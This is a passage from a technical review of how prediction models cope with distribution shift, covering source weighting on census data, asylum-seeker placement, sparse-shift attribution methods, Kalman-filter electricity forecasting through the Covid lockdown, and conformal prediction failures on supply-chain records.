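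| Weighting | Tested on Texas | Tested on Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Falls at first, then rises | Rises from the start |
| Importance | Falls at first, then rises | Rises from the start |
| One weight per source | Falls and stays low | No large rise |

Results for the other states resembled those for either Texas or Washington. The Puerto Rican records widened the range of conditions in the training data, as the warm simulations did for the climate networks, but the relation between a person's characteristics and income differs between Puerto Rico and most states. Importance weighting can make the training sample match Washington's mix of occupations, but it doesn't change the incomes recorded for people in those occupations, such as nurses in Puerto Rico.

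### Cutting the distribution into bins

The method comes from the dense random shift model, which treats each source as a randomly distorted copy of the target, the population for which one wants predictions. The model divides the target's records into $m$ equally likely bins. One bin might contain nurses who earn between $70,000 and $80,000. The model then multiplies each bin's probability by a random number. With four bins and the numbers 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.5, the probabilities change from 25% each to 20%, 30%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

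Now take any quantity $\phi$ that can be calculated from a record, such as income, age or whether the person is a nurse. Its average in the source differs from its average in the target by the sum of many small random changes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that, with many bins and even more records, this difference is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\;\mathrm{sd}(\phi)$$

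where $s$ is the standard deviation of the random numbers divided by their mean. Suppose that $m = 400$, $s = 0.5$ and incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000. The source's average income then typically differs from the target's by 0.5/20 × $40,000 = $1,000.

More records from the same source do not reduce this error, because the random numbers are drawn once per source and every record comes from the same distorted distribution. In the example, even a million records from the source give an estimate of the target's average income no more accurate than 1,600 records from the target would. A second source can help because its distortions are different.

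The relation between features and outcome moves as well. If the bins for well-paid nurses happen to get larger numbers than the bins for badly paid ones, nurses earn more on average in that source. For a group that makes up a share $p$ of the target population, the average outcome moves by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sd}(Y \text{ within the group})}{\sqrt{p}}$$

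If nurses were 4% of the population and their incomes varied as much as everyone else's, their average income would typically move by $5,000, five times as much as the overall average would.

### One weight per source

Some sources have similar distortions. Data from California may resemble data from Washington more than data from Pennsylvania, for example. The model represents this by letting the random numbers for different sources be correlated. Let $\Sigma_{AA}$ and $\Sigma_{BB}$ measure how strongly sources A and B are distorted, and let $\Sigma_{AB}$ measure how far their distortions agree. If the analyst gives A the weight $\beta_A$ and B the weight $\beta_B = 1 - \beta_A$, the expected error beyond that of the best possible fit is proportional to

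$$\beta_A^2\,\Sigma_{AA} + \beta_B^2\,\Sigma_{BB} + 2\beta_A\beta_B\,\Sigma_{AB}$$

Suppose B's averages are typically twice as far from the target as A's, so $\Sigma_{AA} = 1$ and $\Sigma_{BB} = 4$. The table gives the value of this expression for unrelated distortions ($\Sigma_{AB} = 0$) and for distortions with a correlation of 0.5 ($\Sigma_{AB} = 1$).

| Weight on B | Unrelated | Correlation 0.5 |
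|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 3.25 | 3.43 |

When the distortions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and a weight of 20% on B, the worse source, reduces the error by a fifth. When they have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for B is zero. If all records count equally, each record added from B raises B's weight. The errors in the first column then fall before rising, like the error in Texas, while those in the second rise from the start, like the error in Washington. The initial fall in Texas may have a simpler explanation, though. The Californian sample was limited, so more records from almost anywhere would have reduced ordinary estimation error.

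The analyst doesn't know these quantities for real sources and can't compare predicted incomes with true ones in the target. But according to the model, the same expression governs the error in every average, including the averages of the features. The analyst can therefore choose the weights that best reproduce the target's feature averages. Here is a small made-up example with three occupations:

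| Share of workers | Target | Source A | Source B | 75% A and 25% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 6% | 5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Farm workers | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4.5% |
| Programmers | 4% | 5% | 1% | 4.0% |

With weights of 75% on source A and 25% on source B, the squared gaps between target and mixture, in percentage points, add up to 0.5, the smallest sum any pair of weights gives. The sum is 2 for both source A alone and an even mixture. If A has 1,000 records and B has 9,000, each record from A counts 27 times as much as one from B, so a source can't dominate the training data just by being large. In the census experiment, Jeong and Rothenhäusler matched the shares of about 500 occupations. For Washington, the weight on Puerto Rico was close to zero.

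The remaining gaps also indicate how accurate the estimate of average income is. If the weighted feature averages typically miss the target's by 0.025 standard deviations, the model implies that the estimate is off by a similar fraction of a standard deviation, or about $1,000 in the example. A 95% interval for the target's average income would extend about $2,000 either way, and computing it requires no income data from the target.

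The method depends on the features and the outcome shifting to a similar degree. Suppose a state raises its minimum wage without changing its mix of occupations. The occupation shares would still match, so neither the weights nor the interval would reflect the change in incomes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler recommend matching features known to be related to the outcome, although in theory almost any features would do. That advice is sensible, but it suggests that real shifts are less evenly spread than the model assumes.

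Part of the assumption can be checked, because if a shift is made up of many small random changes, the gaps in the feature averages, suitably scaled, should look like draws from a normal distribution. Jeong and Rothenhäusler checked this using measurements of gene activity in human tissues. They approximated the brain's outer layer (the cortex) by a mixture of four other tissues and compared 1,000 quantities, each calculated from a random pair of genes. The frontal cortex got a weight of 0.78 and the cerebellum 0.17, while two kinds of fat tissue shared the remaining 0.05. These weights halved the squared mismatch compared with equal weights, and the leftover gaps showed no visible departure from the model.

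### Placing asylum seekers with outdated outcomes

*Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) uses a related model of random change to develop a different remedy for outcomes that take a long time to observe, a problem the online retailer also had. It studies the placement of asylum seekers in the Netherlands, where an algorithm can suggest one of 35 labour market regions for each family by predicting where its adults are most likely to find work. The outcome is the share of their first two years that the adults spend in work. For people who arrived in the summer of 2018, the newest complete outcomes therefore came from people who had arrived before June 2016.

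Bansak and colleagues compared three approaches. The standard approach trains on those old two-year outcomes. The proxy approach predicts employment in the first year instead, which is already known for people who arrived before June 2017. The hybrid approach uses both:

1. On the older arrivals, fit a model that predicts two-year employment from a person's background and first-year employment.
2. Apply it to the newer arrivals, whose first year is known, to estimate their two-year employment.
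3. Fit a final model that predicts two-year employment from background alone, using these estimates for the newer arrivals and the true outcomes for the older ones.

Suppose that among older arrivals, people who found a job in the first year worked 60% of the two years and everyone else worked 10%. If 20% of older arrivals with a certain background found a job in the first year, the standard prediction for that background is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If 40% of newer arrivals with the same background found a job in the first year, the hybrid approach raises the estimate for them to 30%, a year before their two-year outcomes are known.

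#### Why the first year helps

Let $\kappa_1$ be the strength of the random shift between the older and newer arrivals, and $\kappa_2$ the strength of the shift between the newer arrivals and the people to be placed. Let $V$ be the variance in two-year employment that background leaves unexplained, and $V'$ the smaller variance that remains once first-year employment is also known. With unlimited data, Bansak and colleagues show that the expected squared errors are approximately

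$$\text{standard: } \kappa_1 V + \kappa_2 V, \qquad \text{hybrid: } \kappa_1 V' + \kappa_2 V$$

No method can avoid the $\kappa_2$ term, because the latest shift hasn't affected any known outcome yet. The hybrid approach reduces the other term, and reduces it more when the first year is a better guide to the second.

Their data allow a rough check of this formula. In one test, background alone explained about 13% of the variation in two-year employment, and background plus the first year explained about 64%. If the two shifts are equally strong, the hybrid error should be about 29% lower than the standard one, and the actual reduction was 25%. The table gives the mean squared errors on the real data and in three tests that the researchers made harder by shuffling records.

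| Data | Standard | Proxy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.0101 | 0.0094 | 0.0075 |
| First-year employment shuffled for half the people | 0.0101 | 0.0136 | 0.0098 |
| Background shuffled for half the older arrivals | 0.0126 | 0.0097 | 0.0087 |
| Both | 0.0124 | 0.0135 | 0.0122 |

On the actual data, the typical error fell from 10.0 to 8.7 percentage points of working time, which is still large because people in this group worked only about 14% of the time on average. Nobody can observe the same person in 35 regions, so Bansak and colleagues treated the predictions of a model fitted to all the data, including the test group's later outcomes, as the correct answers. The table therefore compares estimates with better-informed estimates. The hybrid predictions also led to the largest estimated gains in employment when an algorithm used them to assign people to regions, though the proxy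 approach came close.

The theory assumes that one year's shift does not help predict the next. If an event disrupts employment for a single year and conditions then return to normal, older records are more useful for prediction, and the hybrid approach gives too much weight to the disrupted year. Bansak and colleagues also exclude changes so large that all past data become useless, such as a technology that transforms the economy.

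### Has the relation changed, and for whom?

When a model fails in a new state, an analyst could collect more varied data, reweight whole sources or look for a missing feature. The choice is easier if the analyst first knows how much of the failure comes from changes in the features and how much from changes in their relation to the outcome. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, separates the two in a benchmark called WhyShift, which uses five datasets of census and traffic records. The paper is an earlier version of the study by Wang and colleagues that compared 172 pairs of distributions.

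The method compares two places only on the kinds of people who occur in both. A kind of person with frequency $p$ in one place and $q$ in the other gets a weight proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, which is zero if either place has no such people. If a model's error differs between the places on this shared population, the relation between features and outcomes must have changed. The rest of the performance loss comes from differences in who lives where. The calculation requires outcomes from both places, so an analyst can't do it until outcomes from the new state are available.

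The paper examined 169 pairs of places or periods. Among the pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, relation shift accounted for most of the loss in 80% according to the introduction and in 87% according to a later passage. It accounted for less of the loss when the comparison was over time in a single state. For example, a model of public health insurance in New York lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss came from relation shift.

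The distinction also affects which model to choose. When Liu and colleagues changed only the mix of ages in the Californian data, models that were more accurate on the training population also tended to be more accurate on the shifted one, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. From California to Puerto Rico, where relation shift caused 89% of the loss, the $R^2$ was 0.19, so a model's accuracy in California was a poor guide to its accuracy in Puerto Rico. Methods that train for the worst case did well on some shifts and badly on others, and choosing their settings with a small sample from the new place improved them considerably.

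#### English in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues then investigated why the Californian model, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. They trained one model in each place, weighted towards the shared population, and fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. The tree pointed to college graduates with full-time jobs in fields such as management, finance and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

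These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added a feature from the census survey for how well each person speaks English, the loss in accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. As with the share of air-conditioned homes in the electricity example, one missing variable had caused much of the apparent relation shift. The same feature made no significant difference to predictions for South Dakota, where the missing variables are presumably different.

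This result is hard to reconcile with the dense random shift model, which Jeong and Rothenhäusler applied to the same two places. If hundreds of small, unrelated changes separated California from Puerto Rico, no single feature could remove four-fifths of the loss. Source weighting can still work when the shift doesn't fit this model, because it only needs evidence that Puerto Rico differs from the target, whatever the reason, to give it a low weight. But an analyst who uses it doesn't learn about the language barrier, and discards records that an extra feature would have made useful. Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect that real shifts often combine a few large changes with many small ones, and leave methods for that combination to future work.

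### Searching for a few responsible features

Liu and colleagues had to make a good guess to find the language barrier. Other methods assume that only a few features are responsible and search for them automatically. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou do this without any outcomes from the new population. They assume a sparse joint shift, in which the joint distribution of the outcome and at most $m$ features may change in any way, but the remaining features keep the same distribution among people with the same outcome and the same values of the shifted features.

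For example, suppose a new virus variant infects more older people. Among the older people in the training data, 60% of infected people have a fever and 10% of uninfected people do, and these percentages stay the same. If 50% of older people in the new data have a fever, the share $q$ who are infected must satisfy

$$0.6\,q + 0.1\,(1 - q) = 0.5$$

so $q$ is 80%, although nobody has tested them. If fever were equally common in both groups, the equation would give no information about $q$. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this condition: the unshifted features must look sufficiently different for each outcome. Their method, SEES, searches for the set of shifted features and the new outcome frequencies that best explain the new data. It then reweights the old labelled records to estimate the model's accuracy.

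One test of SEES used real Covid records in which the share of positive cases was raised from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. SEES correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated that accuracy had fallen by 16.7 points, close to the true 15.5. A method that assumed label shift estimated a drop of 26.3 points, and one that assumed covariate shift estimated 1.6.

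The researchers built that shift to fit their assumption. They also estimated changes in accuracy between American states for employment and income, and between years for insurance. The table gives the typical errors of these estimates, in percentage points, for the version of SEES designed for continuous features.

| Task | SEES | Assuming label shift | Assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
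| Employment | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues report errors up to 66% lower than those of standard methods, but that figure compares SEES with the worse alternative on insurance. Against the better alternative on each task, the reductions are 44%, 37% and 19%. These are useful gains, but the accuracy estimates don't show whether SEES found the right features, since nobody knows which features shifted between real states. In the simulations, the errors often grew as more features shifted, so dense shifts would be a problem.

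#### When some new outcomes are known

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, require labelled records from the new population and make a weaker assumption. The features may change in any way, but only a few of them may change their relation to the outcome. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model $\hat f$ and adds a correction for each feature, choosing the corrections $\delta_j$ that minimize

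$$\sum_i \ell\Big(y_i,\; \hat f(x_i) + \sum_j \delta_j\,\phi_j(x_i)\Big) + \lambda \sum_j |\delta_j|$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction, and each $\phi_j$ is a simple function of the features, such as a single feature's value. The second term is a penalty that sets most corrections to exactly zero. The method identifies the features with nonzero corrections as responsible.

This search addresses the case in the worked example where one unknown coefficient out of two hundred had drifted. Under Lyu and colleagues' assumptions, the squared error of the corrections is at most a constant times $a \log K / n$, where $a$ is the number of shifted terms, $K$ the number of candidates and $n$ the number of new records. In the example, $a \log K$ is about 5, whereas the error of a full refit grows with the number of coefficients, which is two hundred. The bound doesn't give an exact number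 of records because the constant is unspecified, but the search should need far fewer than a full refit.

If the old model is poor, its existing errors can be mistaken for a change in the relation between features and outcome. One version of SGShift therefore fits extra corrections to the old and new data together, so that only what is specific to the new data counts as a shift. Another version creates an artificial copy of each feature, with no connection to the outcome, and drops any real feature that seems no more important than its copy.

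Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of medical records with 30 to 64 features. They kept the real patients but generated new outcomes, changing how selected features affected them, so they knew which features had shifted. They report AUROCs above 0.9, which here means that a shifted feature ranked above an unshifted one more than nine times in ten. They also report finding over 90% of the shifted features at a threshold that falsely flags 10% of the unshifted ones. If three of 33 features had shifted, the method would also flag about three unshifted ones at that threshold, so an analyst should treat the flagged features as leads to investigate.

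These scores apply to shifts that were constructed to be sparse. If every coefficient has moved slightly, the penalty still produces a short list of the features whose changes were largest or easiest to detect. An analyst can check the list by applying its corrections to the model and testing it on new labelled records that were not used in the search. If the corrected model is nearly as accurate as one trained on plenty of local data, a few features explain most of the shift. If a large gap remains, the shift may be dense, or a variable may be missing that none of the recorded features can replace.

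### Do causal features transfer better?

An alternative to searching for the features that shifted is to choose features whose relation to the outcome should not shift. Causes of the outcome are natural candidates. The argument is that education influences income in every state, while a feature that is only correlated with high income, such as a person's type of health insurance, may be correlated with it in one state and not in another.

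Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly cause the outcome, then trained models on those features alone and on all available features. They tested the models on the training population and on a different one. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were more accurate on both populations, and their accuracy fell no more between the two than that of the causal models. Methods designed to find causal or invariant relations automatically did no better than the researchers' own selection.

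Defenders of causal selection can reply that it is meant to protect against extreme changes in the features, not to give the best accuracy in ordinary new populations. The causal coefficient gave this protection in the example with the two hospitals, but American states and hospital wards may not differ enough for it to help. Defenders can also point to incomplete data. If the table doesn't record how well people speak English, the relation between education and income can differ between California and Puerto Rico even though education is a cause of income.

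Both points are fair, but they support the theory more than its use in practice. An analyst with a census table has to work with the recorded features and the actual differences between states, and under those conditions discarding the other features reduced accuracy in every task. Nastl and Hardt also checked that misclassifying some of the features would not change their conclusion.

In the model used by Bansak and colleagues, the error from a random shift is proportional to the variance that the features leave unexplained. A feature that improves predictions reduces this variance, whether or not it is a cause, which may be why the extra features could help even when the relation between features and outcome shifts. First-year employment probably doesn't cause all of the second year's work, but it carries information about motivation, health and local contacts that the records lack. Such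 features become dangerous when their own link to the outcome changes sharply, as happened with the emailed discounts at the online retailer.

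## Electricity demand and business records through the Covid shock

In March 2020, French electricity demand fell within days as the government closed non-essential businesses and told people to stay at home. Grids can store little electricity, so suppliers plan production from forecasts, and large errors are expensive. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested the kind of model that EDF, the main French supplier, relies on. It is a generalized additive model, which adds up separate effects:

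$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_{t,j}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is demand, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and each $f_j$ is a curve or a coefficient for one input or a pair of inputs. The inputs are the day of the week, the time of year, demand one day and one week earlier, and several measures of temperature. Each of the 48 half-hours of the day has its own model, trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

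The model relates temperature to electricity demand with a fitted curve, like the one that bent at 22 °C, but this curve also accounts for winter heating. A milder winter moves the average day along the curve to temperatures that also occurred in the training winters. From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the forecasts were off by only 1.39% on average.

The lockdown changed working hours, industry and commuting at the same time, and none of the forecasting inputs recorded these changes directly. Demand on a Tuesday began to follow the daily pattern of a Saturday. The forecasts fell somewhat because the previous day's demand was an input, but they stayed too high. The average error in the first month was 4.83%.

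### Why a few coefficients can be enough

After two weeks of lockdown, the model for each half-hour of the day had 14 new records, but the effects of day type and past demand alone have 22 coefficients, and the curves have more. Refitting the whole model on only the new records would leave most coefficients undetermined, and those records included no midsummer or midwinter days. Adding the new records to more than seven years of old data would hardly change the fit.

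Obst and colleagues instead froze the shape of each effect and let only its size change, which left ten numbers to adjust per half-hour. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, write this kind of model as

$$f(t, x) = h_0(t) + \sum_j \big(1 + h_j(t)\big)\, g_j(x_j)$$

where the curves $g_j$ come from years of data and the adjustments $h_j$ change over time. If closed offices reduce the effect of cold weather by a tenth, $h_j = -0.1$ lowers the whole temperature curve, including at temperatures that have not yet occurred during the lockdown. A few days of data can therefore correct forecasts for many conditions, provided that the shape of the curve still holds. A new daily rhythm doesn't violate this assumption, because each half-hour has its own adjustments.

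### One update of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which weather services also use to correct forecasts, sets the size of each adjustment. For a single multiplier $\theta$ on a frozen forecast $f$, the daily update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{P f}{f^2 P + \sigma^2}\,(y - \theta f), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P - \frac{P^2 f^2}{f^2 P + \sigma^2} + Q$$

$P$ is the variance expressing uncertainty about $\theta$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in demand, and $Q$ is the variance of the daily change in $\theta$.

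Suppose the frozen model predicts 50 gigawatts, $\theta$ is 1, $P$ is 0.0004 and $\sigma^2$ is 1. Demand turns out to be 45 gigawatts, so the error is −5 gigawatts. The fraction in the first formula is 0.02/2 = 0.01, and $\theta$ falls to 0.95. Under the same conditions, the next forecast is 47.5 gigawatts, which corrects half the error.

Later updates depend on $Q$. With $Q = 0$, $P$ falls to 0.0002, and the next update corrects only a third of the remaining error, the one after that a quarter, and so on. After years of data, this "static" filter barely responds to a new day's data. With $Q = 0.0002$, $P$ returns to 0.0004 every day, and the filter keeps correcting half of the remaining error. This "dynamic" filter adapts faster but also follows more of the noise.

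Obst and colleagues chose $Q$ using data from before the pandemic, when the effects changed slowly. They also tried filters with a "break", which make $Q$ very large on the first day of lockdown and then return it to its usual value. In the example, raising $P$ to 0.04 would make the filter correct 99% of the next error. These filters need someone to supply the date of the break, which was easy for a lockdown the government had announced.

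The table gives typical errors (root mean squared errors) in megawatts.

| Method | 1 Sept to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Static Kalman filter | 1,077 | 2,923 | 1,588 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 979 | 2,351 | 1,002 |
| Static filter with break | – | 1,954 | 855 |
| Dynamic filter with break | – | 1,902 | 854 |
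| Fine-tuning | – | 1,917 | 938 |
| Adjustment from Italy | – | 2,364 | 2,713 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Weighted combination without Saturday rule | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| Weighted combination with Saturday rule | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

The dynamic filter with a break reduced the error by 36% in the first month and by 51% afterwards. The break made a large difference, since the static filter barely reduced the error without it. All these errors would be larger in practice, because the researchers used observed temperatures instead of forecasts.

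Fine-tuning starts from the old coefficients and adjusts them all slightly, taking 50 to 100 small steps that reduce the error on the lockdown data. It did nearly as well as the best filter. Only the coefficients on past demand moved noticeably. For example, the coefficient linking Monday's demand to Sunday's fell sharply because demand no longer jumped at the start of the working week. The method may partly explain this pattern, since a few steps mainly change the coefficients of inputs with large values, and past demand is in the tens of thousands of megawatts.

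Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to adjust their French model. They fine-tuned an Italian model on the first days of Italy's lockdown, scaled the resulting changes in its coefficients to French demand, and added them to the French coefficients. On 16 and 17 March, the adjusted model had an error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the dynamic filter with a break. By the second period, it was worse than the fixed model because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

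### Weighting several forecasters

An engineer who can't tell in advance which method will work can run all of them and weight them by their recent performance. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, give a simple form of the rule that the French studies use. After each outcome, forecaster $j$ adds to its score the amount

$$2\,(\hat y - y)(\hat y - \tilde y_j)$$

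where $\hat y$ is the combined forecast, $y$ the outcome and $\tilde y_j$ the forecaster's own prediction. The next weights are proportional to the scores, with negative scores counted as zero.

Suppose three forecasters predict 48, 58 and 44 gigawatts, and equal weights give a combined forecast of 50. Demand turns out to be 46. The scores are 16, −64 and 48, so the new weights are 25%, 0% and 75%. If the forecasters repeat their predictions, the combined forecast is 45. The first and third forecasters were both off by 2 gigawatts, but the third gets three times the weight because the combined forecast was too high and the third forecaster predicted lower demand than the first.

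The Saturday rule, which uses the fixed model but treats every day as a Saturday, was the least accurate method in the first month. Including it still cut the error of the combination from 2,014 to 1,636 megawatts, because the other methods tended to predict too much and the Saturday rule too little. An average with positive weights cannot be lower than the lowest forecast in it, so the combination needed some forecasts that erred on the low side.

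Obst and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as close to that before the pandemic. This is fair for the second period, when the combination's error was about 1.5%, compared with 1.3% before the lockdown, but in the first month the error was still 2.5%.

### Later tests

A forecasting competition in early 2021 tested these methods in real time on a region with an average demand of 1.1 gigawatts. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, by the winners de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), compares models trained on pre-2020 data. The fixed additive model had an average error of 22.7 megawatts. Adding a Kalman filter reduced the error to 15.3 megawatts when the filter was tuned on the calm years, and to 12.4 when it was allowed to adapt faster. A random forest retrained daily on all available data had an error of 15.0, and a weighted combination of models had an error of 10.9.

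The winners also changed their procedure by hand during the month, for instance by relying on whichever method had done best the previous week. Their final error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had left the initial procedure unchanged.

French electricity demand fell again in the winter of 2022–23, after energy prices soared and the government asked people to save electricity. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) found that demand from 10 October to 1 March was 10.6% below the level expected for the temperature and season. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) starts the period on 4 October and gives the same average. This shift lasted much longer than the first lockdown and had no announced start date. The fixed additive model had a typical error of 2.3 gigawatts, which a dynamic Kalman filter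 reduced to 1.4.

Doumèche and colleagues also added a missing variable, an estimate of how many people were at work, using mobile phone data from the operator Orange. This lowered the fixed model's error only from 2.3 to 2.17 gigawatts, but lowered the best combination's error from 1.4 to 1.16. The extra variable helped most in models that also adapted, perhaps because people were saving electricity at home and at work for reasons that can't be inferred from their movements.

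Wang and colleagues revisited the first lockdown using seven forecasting models trained on data from 2012–2018. They added 16 corrections, each a linear combination of the seven forecasts refitted daily by least squares. The corrections differ in how quickly old errors lose weight. Their nominal memories range from 20 to 5,000 days, except for one correction that never discounts old errors. They then used the weighting rule to choose among the corrections and the original forecasts. The table gives typical errors for daily French demand, in megawatts.

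| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed model | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 |
| Weighted fixed models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| TabICL, given all new data daily | 670 | 2,944 | 687 |
| TabICL with an index of Covid policies | 668 | 1,133 | 700 |
| Weighted fixed models and Kalman corrections | 634 | 1,185 | 600 |
| Weighted fixed models and 16 corrections | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |

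TabICL is a large pretrained model for tabular data. Giving it every new record daily, a form of retraining on recent data, helped little during the 56 days of lockdown. The error fell by more than 60% when the model also received a published index of how strict government policies were. The index had no history before 2020, so the model had to learn its effect during the lockdown. The index probably helped by marking the lockdown days as different, so that years of older records no longer outweighed them.

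The best single memory length was 1,000 days before the lockdown, about 44 days during it and more than 3,000 days afterwards. No one could have known these values in advance, which is the reason to run several memory lengths at once. The method helps less when all the original models make the same mistakes, and the gain was below 0.5% on two other datasets where they did.

Yannig Goude of EDF co-authored all four of these forecasting studies, and three of them use French national demand, so the evidence is less independent than the number of tests suggests.

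### Prediction sets on business records

Some models choose among many options instead of predicting a number. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight such tasks on supply-chain records, including predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. The models were boosted trees trained on records from before February 2020. For each order, they produced a set of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time.

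The technique for building these sets is conformal prediction. It uses calibration records, which have known answers but played no part in training:

1. For each calibration record, rank the options by predicted probability and add up the probabilities until reaching the right one. If the options have 60%, 25% and 15% and the second is right, the score is 0.85.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of the scores do not exceed, say 0.92.
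3. For a new order, include every option whose running total is at most 0.92. With probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the running totals are 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, so the set contains the first two options.

Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer. It is at least 90% on average, however poor the model, if the new records and the calibration records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this condition.

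Lee calibrated the sets on records from February to July 2020 and tested them on later ones. For each task, the percentages are averages over 50 models that differed only in their random seeds.

| Task | Options | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
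| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Trade terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Trade terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the three worst tasks, the models became more confident as coverage collapsed. Lee describes them as confidently wrong, but some of the lost coverage could come from overconfidence in correct answers. Accuracy on shipping conditions rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6. Under the scoring rule above, a model that gives its top option 99% produces an empty set, which counts as a miss even if that option is right.

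#### What retraining recovered

Lee retrained the models for the three worst tasks every quarter. Coverage rose by 18.9 percentage points for shipping conditions and by 15.5 for payment terms. For the sales group, it rose only from 0.0% to 2.2%.

Even the largest gain is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.036, but correcting for the three tasks tested raises this to 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison also used only one random seed. The confidence interval for shipping conditions implies that coverage varied across the 50 models with a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is more than the gain from retraining. Adding 18.9 points to the average coverage of 21.8% would still leave it below half its target.

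For predicting shipping conditions and the sales group, the most important input was the document number, which is new for every order. A model retrained each quarter therefore learns about numbers that will rarely recur, much as the Boston models learned about item codes that the hospital had stopped using. But document numbers were just as new in 2019, and in a test using only data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most 2 points on any task. Something else must have changed in 2020, perhaps how the numbers related to kinds of orders. A natural next test would be to train without the document number.

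### When there are no new outcomes to train on

In the first days after a shift, an organisation has little or no new data to retrain the model on. It can still monitor the model, withhold some of its predictions or switch to a simpler rule.

#### Monitoring

Software can compare new inputs with old ones without outcome data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares ways of doing this. One method tests each feature separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions, and requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many features. Another trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on records not used to train it, the data have shifted.

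Such tests detect shifts, but they don't measure harm. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new records, a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level detects a gap of about 6 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. With 90,000 of each, it detects a gap of about 0.6 points. In Lee's study, three standard detectors flagged all eight tasks, including the sales office, where coverage did not fall. The rank correlation between their readings and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. The study counted one detector, the population stability index, as positive above 0.002, although the usual alarm level is 0.1.

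Lee proposes a different warning sign, the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its top feature. Across 16 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.853 with the loss of coverage. The evidence for using it as an alarm is weaker, because Lee derived the 40% alarm level from the eight supply-chain tasks, and only two of the eight outside datasets had a serious loss of coverage. The alarm detected one of those two. The measure also worked much worse for random forests and neural networks.

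Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging harm directly by labeling the records that the classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model on them. This requires far fewer labels than retraining does. But these records are the least typical, so the test can exaggerate the overall harm. Monitoring also takes up staff time when alarms turn out to be harmless.

#### Abstaining

A company can also use the model only for clear cases and pass the rest to people. The usual criterion is the model's confidence, but this would have failed here because confidence rose in the three worst tasks. The company would have passed fewer orders to its staff just as the sets stopped containing the right answers.

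Adaptive conformal inference uses past errors as well as confidence, making the sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. In Lee's tests this raised coverage by 47.5 points for shipping conditions, 60.0 for payment terms and 71.8 for the sales group. The sets for the sales group then contained 74–89% of the 459 options, or at least 340. A clerk who receives such a list still has to do all the work of choosing, so the method in effect abstains on nearly every order. For shipping conditions, the sets had about 14 of 45 options, which still narrows the search. The method also requires the right answers soon after each prediction.

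Electricity suppliers can't abstain in this sense, because they have to schedule some amount of production. When the French forecasts failed in March 2020, experts corrected them by hand. However, the winners of the 2021 competition found that people don't always do better than models.

#### Falling back on a simpler rule

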